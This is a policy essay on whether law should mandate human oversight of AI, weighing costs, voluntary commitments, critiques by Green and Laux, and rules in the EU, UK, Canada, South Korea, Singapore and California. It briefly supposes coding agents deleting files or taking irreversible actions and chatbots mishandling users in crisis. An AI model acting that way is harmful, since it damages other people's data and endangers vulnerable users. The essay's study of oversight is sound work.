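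Yet being able to override or stop the chatbot is not enough either. By the time a counsellor overrides a harmful message, the user has read it, and stopping the chatbot could leave someone without help mid-crisis. For this system, a safe state means handing the user over to a trained person or a crisis line. The provider has to decide beforehand what triggers the handover, tell users when a person may read their messages, and have someone available to take over. It should also check some conversations that triggered nothing, with users' agreement, because a person in danger may never use the words the software looks for.

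A small provider may not be able to pay for a night counsellor. That is not a good reason to run the chatbot unattended, since users may need help most at night. The provider could share a night service with other apps or close the chatbot after midnight, although closing it would leave some users with nobody to talk to.

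## Whether the law should require oversight more widely

Without a legal mandate, the provider of a mental-health chatbot can hire a night counsellor this year and let the counsellor go next year when money is short. A mandate would prevent that, but it would also bind companies whose systems are harmless, and legislators would have to write it without having seen most of the systems it covers. Someone can therefore think that this provider ought to have a counsellor and still oppose a law requiring human oversight of AI in general.

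### One rule for very different systems

A refund chatbot, a coding agent and a mental-health chatbot need different kinds of oversight, so a law that prescribed one kind for all three would suit at most one. Legislators can avoid this by writing in general terms, as they did in Article 14, but then someone else has to supply the detail.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that this has worked badly. The European standards are meant to cover sectors as different as healthcare, policing and education, and she thinks a standard that works in one will be nearly meaningless in another. She also argues that the 2026 amendments moved the AI Act's deadlines without fixing its design, and that such complex rules favour companies with enough lawyers, money and time to work through them.

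Raposo does praise the new ban on AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent, because it addresses a specific, identifiable problem. Her criticism is a strong argument against a general duty of oversight, but a much weaker one against a narrow duty, such as requiring companion chatbots to connect users in danger with a person. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy brief based on 15 interviews, also supports a more sector-specific approach and recommends that the EU update its provisions on human oversight.

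Technology can also change faster than the rules. A 2025 law requiring a person to approve every command from a coding agent would have locked in a check that missed most dangerous commands when Anthropic tested it. The standards bodies' missed deadlines are weaker evidence, though they are often cited. Caroli points out in *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus* that the standards are voluntary and the Act can apply without them. She considers the member states' delay in setting up their enforcement authorities a bigger obstacle. The missed deadlines do show that detailed standards take a long time to write, which is a reason to keep detail out of the law itself.

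Anthropic takes a similar view of agents, and wrote in February 2026 that it was "too early to mandate specific interaction patterns". It argued that a duty to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer, and that policymakers should ask whether people are in a position to monitor an agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this view, since customers value its agents more when they work without interruption. Its evidence also comes from its own customers, and nearly half of the agent actions it studied were in software engineering. Even so, the argument fits what is known about approval fatigue, though it is not a reason to oppose a duty to make intervention possible.

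A narrower rule could require human approval only for irreversible actions. In the company's data, 0.8% of the actions that customers' agents took through its programming interface appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer, so this rule would interrupt people about eight times in every 1,000 actions. An AI model classified the actions without seeing the customers' whole systems, so the real share could be higher. Legislators would also have to define "irreversible".

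### What a wider duty would cost

Before the European Commission proposed the AI Act, it commissioned a study of what the high-risk requirements would cost. *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (Renda, Arroyo and colleagues, 2021) estimated that five requirements would cost €29,277 a year for a hypothetical AI system worth €170,000. Human oversight accounted for €7,764 of this, about 27%, and only the requirement for robustness and accuracy cost more.

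Of the €7,764, €6,400 pays for a tenth of a data scientist's working time, €500 for software, and the rest for 27 hours of other staff time at €32 an hour. Renda and colleagues stress how uncertain this estimate is. They did not know how many existing systems lacked adequate oversight, what kind of oversight would count as meaningful, or whether companies would have to redesign their systems. Most experts at one of their workshops thought €32 an hour was too low for AI specialists. But a company that already oversees its systems would have less to add.

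The €7,764 estimate covers monitoring and the ability to intervene, but not review of every decision. It pays for a tenth of a full-time job, or about 16 hours a month. If the online shop's chatbot makes 10,000 refund decisions a month, the data scientist has less than six seconds for each. Paying clerks €1.50 to review each refund would cost €180,000 a year, about 23 times as much, so the estimate doesn't show that a wider mandate requiring approval of each decision would be cheap.

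Even the cheaper kind of oversight adds up. A company with 50 unlisted systems would pay €388,200 a year if each cost as much as the hypothetical one, compared with €38,820 for only the five that could do serious damage. The €388,200 is probably too high, because many of the 50 would be simple, but somebody would still have to read the law and write the documentation, even for the internal summariser.

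Cost estimates for the whole EU differ widely. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, used the same study to calculate that the Act would cost European businesses €10.9 billion a year by 2025, while Renda and colleagues put compliance at €726 million for that year. The Center seems to have applied the cost to all AI, whereas Renda and colleagues counted only high-risk systems and subtracted the cost of what companies already did. The Center's figure is therefore a poor forecast for the AI Act but more relevant to a mandate covering all AI. Oversight's 27% share of it would be about €2.9 billion a year, which is best treated as a rough upper limit.

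These figures don't show whether a mandate would be worthwhile, because they leave out the harm that oversight would prevent. The UK government's *Evidence to support the analysis of impacts for artificial intelligence governance* notes that the EU study calculated only the cost of compliance. The study left out wider effects, such as higher prices for consumers, changes in their trust and any special burden on small firms. Some companies told Renda and colleagues that they might avoid making regulated AI. Users would lose a useful service if a company did so because it was small, though they would lose little if the company was careless.

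### Harm to people who had no choice

A company whose coding agent wipes its files bears the loss from its own decision not to keep a backup, but when a mental-health chatbot mishandles a crisis, the loss falls on a user who had no say in how many counsellors the provider employed and probably couldn't find out. The provider may be making a sensible business decision at someone else's expense, as with the refunds that were worth a clerk's time to customers but not to the shop. An EU official quoted by Tech Monitor defended the AI Act on these grounds, saying that people's rights and safety "cannot be left to the good will of companies".

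Competition can also put providers that choose to oversee their AI at a disadvantage. Suppose two providers sell equally capable chatbots for €170,000, and one of them spends €7,764 a year on oversight. If it passes on the cost, its chatbot becomes 4.6% more expensive because of a safeguard that buyers can't see. A mandate would remove this disadvantage by imposing the cost on both providers, provided that the authorities enforce it. If they seldom check, a provider could pay someone to write an oversight policy without carrying it out, and the one that pays a data scientist to do the oversight would still have higher costs.

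Customers sometimes reward human involvement, but the German savings-bank experiment showed that they may do so whether or not the person improves the result.

### How companies have kept voluntary promises

No study appears to have tracked whether companies keep promises about human oversight in particular, so the best evidence comes from other promises about AI safety. Sixteen companies signed eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024, including commitments to test models for dangerous abilities and report their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues turned these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence that each company had met them by the end of 2024.

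The average score was 54%. OpenAI had the highest, at 83%, and Apple the lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero.

A company that scored zero may still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence that it did. It might, for example, protect its model weights very well and keep the details secret for security reasons. Most of the commitments did not require disclosure, and nobody had set up a way to monitor them, so outsiders often could not tell whether a company had kept its word. Wang and colleagues regard this as the main flaw in the scheme.

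Companies have not always kept promises to publish either, even though publication is easier to check. Twenty AI companies promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight had not published one.

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company withdrawing a promise under competitive pressure. Its policy had committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes. On 24 February, the company released a new version without that commitment (Anthropic, 2026). An executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer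 bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

Pausing development of a frontier model costs far more than adding a stop button, so most companies would find a promise of oversight easier to keep than a promise to pause. The company's explanation still supports a mandate, because it said in effect that it could not commit to a safeguard its competitors were free to skip.

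A company can change its voluntary policy by itself. Lawmakers can also give in to pressure, as the EU did when it postponed its high-risk rules, but Parliament and the Council had to vote on that delay and publish new dates. Voluntary promises still have value. GovAI notes that frameworks like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

Outsiders would struggle to verify even a sincere promise about AI agents. Anthropic acknowledges that companies admit uncertainty and use their own methods to test how well agents resist malicious instructions, and that "none are independently verified".

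### Oversight as an excuse for a flawed system

A mandate would help little if companies could satisfy it on paper. That would be quite easy where the law requires something as hard to observe as awareness of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation bias in the AI Act*, examine how difficult that requirement is to enforce. They also argue that the Act concentrates on providers and does not adequately address design and working conditions as causes of the bias.

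Ben Green raises a more serious objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), which examines 41 policies that restrict fully automated decisions or require officials to keep discretion over them. He finds that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them, and that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt algorithms they should not use at all. When someone points out that an algorithm is unreliable or unfair, the agency can answer that a person makes the final decision.

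One of his examples is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The court allowed this even though the program's maker kept the method secret, relying partly on the judges' discretion to disagree with a score. But a judge who cannot see how the program produced the score has little basis for deciding when to disagree.

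Another example is facial recognition in Detroit, where the police relied on human review of the software's matches. In 2020 the police chief said the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone. Earlier that year the police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams for theft after a false match. A tool with that error rate would have been very hard to defend without the promise of review.

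Green proposes replacing human oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. First, an agency must justify using an algorithm for the task at all, and show with evidence that its proposed oversight will work. Then the public must be able to review the justification, and the agency may adopt the system only after democratic approval. Under this proposal, Detroit's police would have had to test whether officers could reliably reject false matches before arresting anyone based on a match.

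The proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but it could favour existing practice. Nobody has to justify letting officials decide without an algorithm, though they may decide worse, so a fair test would compare both ways of deciding. The proposal is also meant for governments. A public vote on an online shop's refund chatbot would be excessive, though the shop could reasonably be required to produce evidence before it advertises human review.

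Johann Laux also thinks the answer lies in how institutions are designed, but he pays more attention to what happens after a system goes into use. He assumes that overseers may lack skill or have the wrong incentives, and borrows safeguards that democracies use against bad officials. He suggests rotating auditors, because an auditor who wants a company's business again next year has a reason to be lenient, though he admits that a new auditor knows the system less well. Two people are usually too few to pool their knowledge when deciding together, so he would add a third, including under the AI Act's two-person rule for face matches.

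Laux also wants transparency, ways for affected people to complain or sue, and oversight bodies with comparable expertise that can check one another. He largely agrees with Green about requiring evidence, but warns that a written justification can create false certainty. An agency can count injuries, but there is no agreed way to measure whether overseers protect people's rights well enough.

The two proposals complement each other because Green's would keep some bad systems from going into use, while Laux's would make it harder for oversight to decay once a system is running. Both would make it harder to satisfy a mandate just by naming a reviewer, and neither requires the law to choose an oversight pattern.

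### Where four countries draw the line

In April 2021, Renda and colleagues found that no country had yet attempted a comprehensive law on AI. The EU and South Korea have since passed such laws, while other countries impose narrower duties or rely on guidance.

| Country | What the law requires | What it leaves to guidance or choice |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | People can obtain human intervention after a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement | Oversight of AI systems in general |
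| Canada | In federal government, a person must make the final decision at the two highest of four impact levels | Oversight in most private companies |
| South Korea | Companies must provide human management and supervision of "high-impact" AI | Oversight of other AI |
| Singapore | No general duty to oversee AI | How much human involvement a system needs |

The British duty depends on the decision and the person it affects, so it would help a customer who loses a large refund, but it does not require anyone to watch a coding agent.

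Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making comes closest to Green's proposal, because federal departments must assess a system's impact before using it and must publish the result, although they don't need public approval. A bill that would have regulated private companies' AI lapsed in January 2025, and a voluntary code covers advanced generative AI.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it relies on a list of sensitive uses, including hiring and loan decisions, so a refund chatbot would normally fall outside it. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

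Singapore's model framework advises organisations to match the level of human involvement to the probability and severity of harm. The country added another voluntary framework, for AI agents, in January 2026. None of the four requires human oversight of every AI system.

### Between free choice and a full mandate

One middle course is "comply or explain", which Britain uses for the corporate governance of listed companies. For AI, this would require every organisation either to make intervention possible or to record why it had not. The summariser's owner could still meet the requirement with two sentences, but a company with 50 systems might paste the same two sentences into all 50 files. An authority would therefore need the power to ask for the reasons and reject bad ones, as it can with the AI Act's exemption for systems that do not materially influence a decision.

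A duty to test oversight would address the problem more directly. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* argued for one while the Act was still a proposal, using the death of Elaine Herzberg as its example. Uber's car had an operator, but it alerted them to take over 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late to intervene usefully. A realistic drill could have revealed that before anyone was hurt.

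The law could also make companies publish what they find. Wang and colleagues recommend commitments that are precise, suited to the company and publicly verifiable, with a progress report after six months. For the refund chatbot, the report could give the number of cases per clerk, the share of planted errors the clerks caught and their rate of false overrides. A company could improve its results by planting obvious errors, so an outsider should choose them. That costs money and would be hard to justify for a system that can do little damage.

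Even without a new law for everyone, public bodies can require more oversight of the AI systems they buy. A city that buys a chatbot for its housing office can insist on a working stop function and an annual test, and refuse to pay if the supplier doesn't provide them. This affects only companies that want public contracts, so it wouldn't help someone who downloads a companion app at home.

Liability leaves the provider free to choose any pattern that prevents the harm, which answers much of the objection that systems differ too much for one rule. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers medically recognised psychological harm, so it could apply to a defective mental-health chatbot. But compensation comes too late for a user who has died, and a small provider may have no money to pay it. Victims may also struggle to prove what went wrong. In 2022 the European Commission proposed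 a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but in February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

The summariser seems to need only a short recorded reason, since the company that skips oversight bears most of the loss. The refund chatbot needs a way for customers to reach someone who can reverse a decision, and the law could require that without prescribing how the shop must review the other 9,000 refunds. Oversight of a coding agent that works only on its owner's files can be left to the owner. If the agent can delete other people's data, a duty to protect them from irreversible actions is easier to defend, though a tested backup should satisfy that duty as well as an approval prompt does.

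The mental-health chatbot is the strongest case for a mandate. Its users cannot judge the safeguards, the harm can be permanent, and a provider may save money by not staffing the night shift. Since January 2026, a narrow California law has required operators of companion chatbots to maintain and publish a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, which includes referring them to a crisis service. The law does not require operators to have a person watching the conversations.

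The EU would find it harder to add such a rule. The European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list on its own only if they belong to one of the eight areas already in Annex III, and companionship is not one of them. Parliament and the Council would probably have to amend the Act again.
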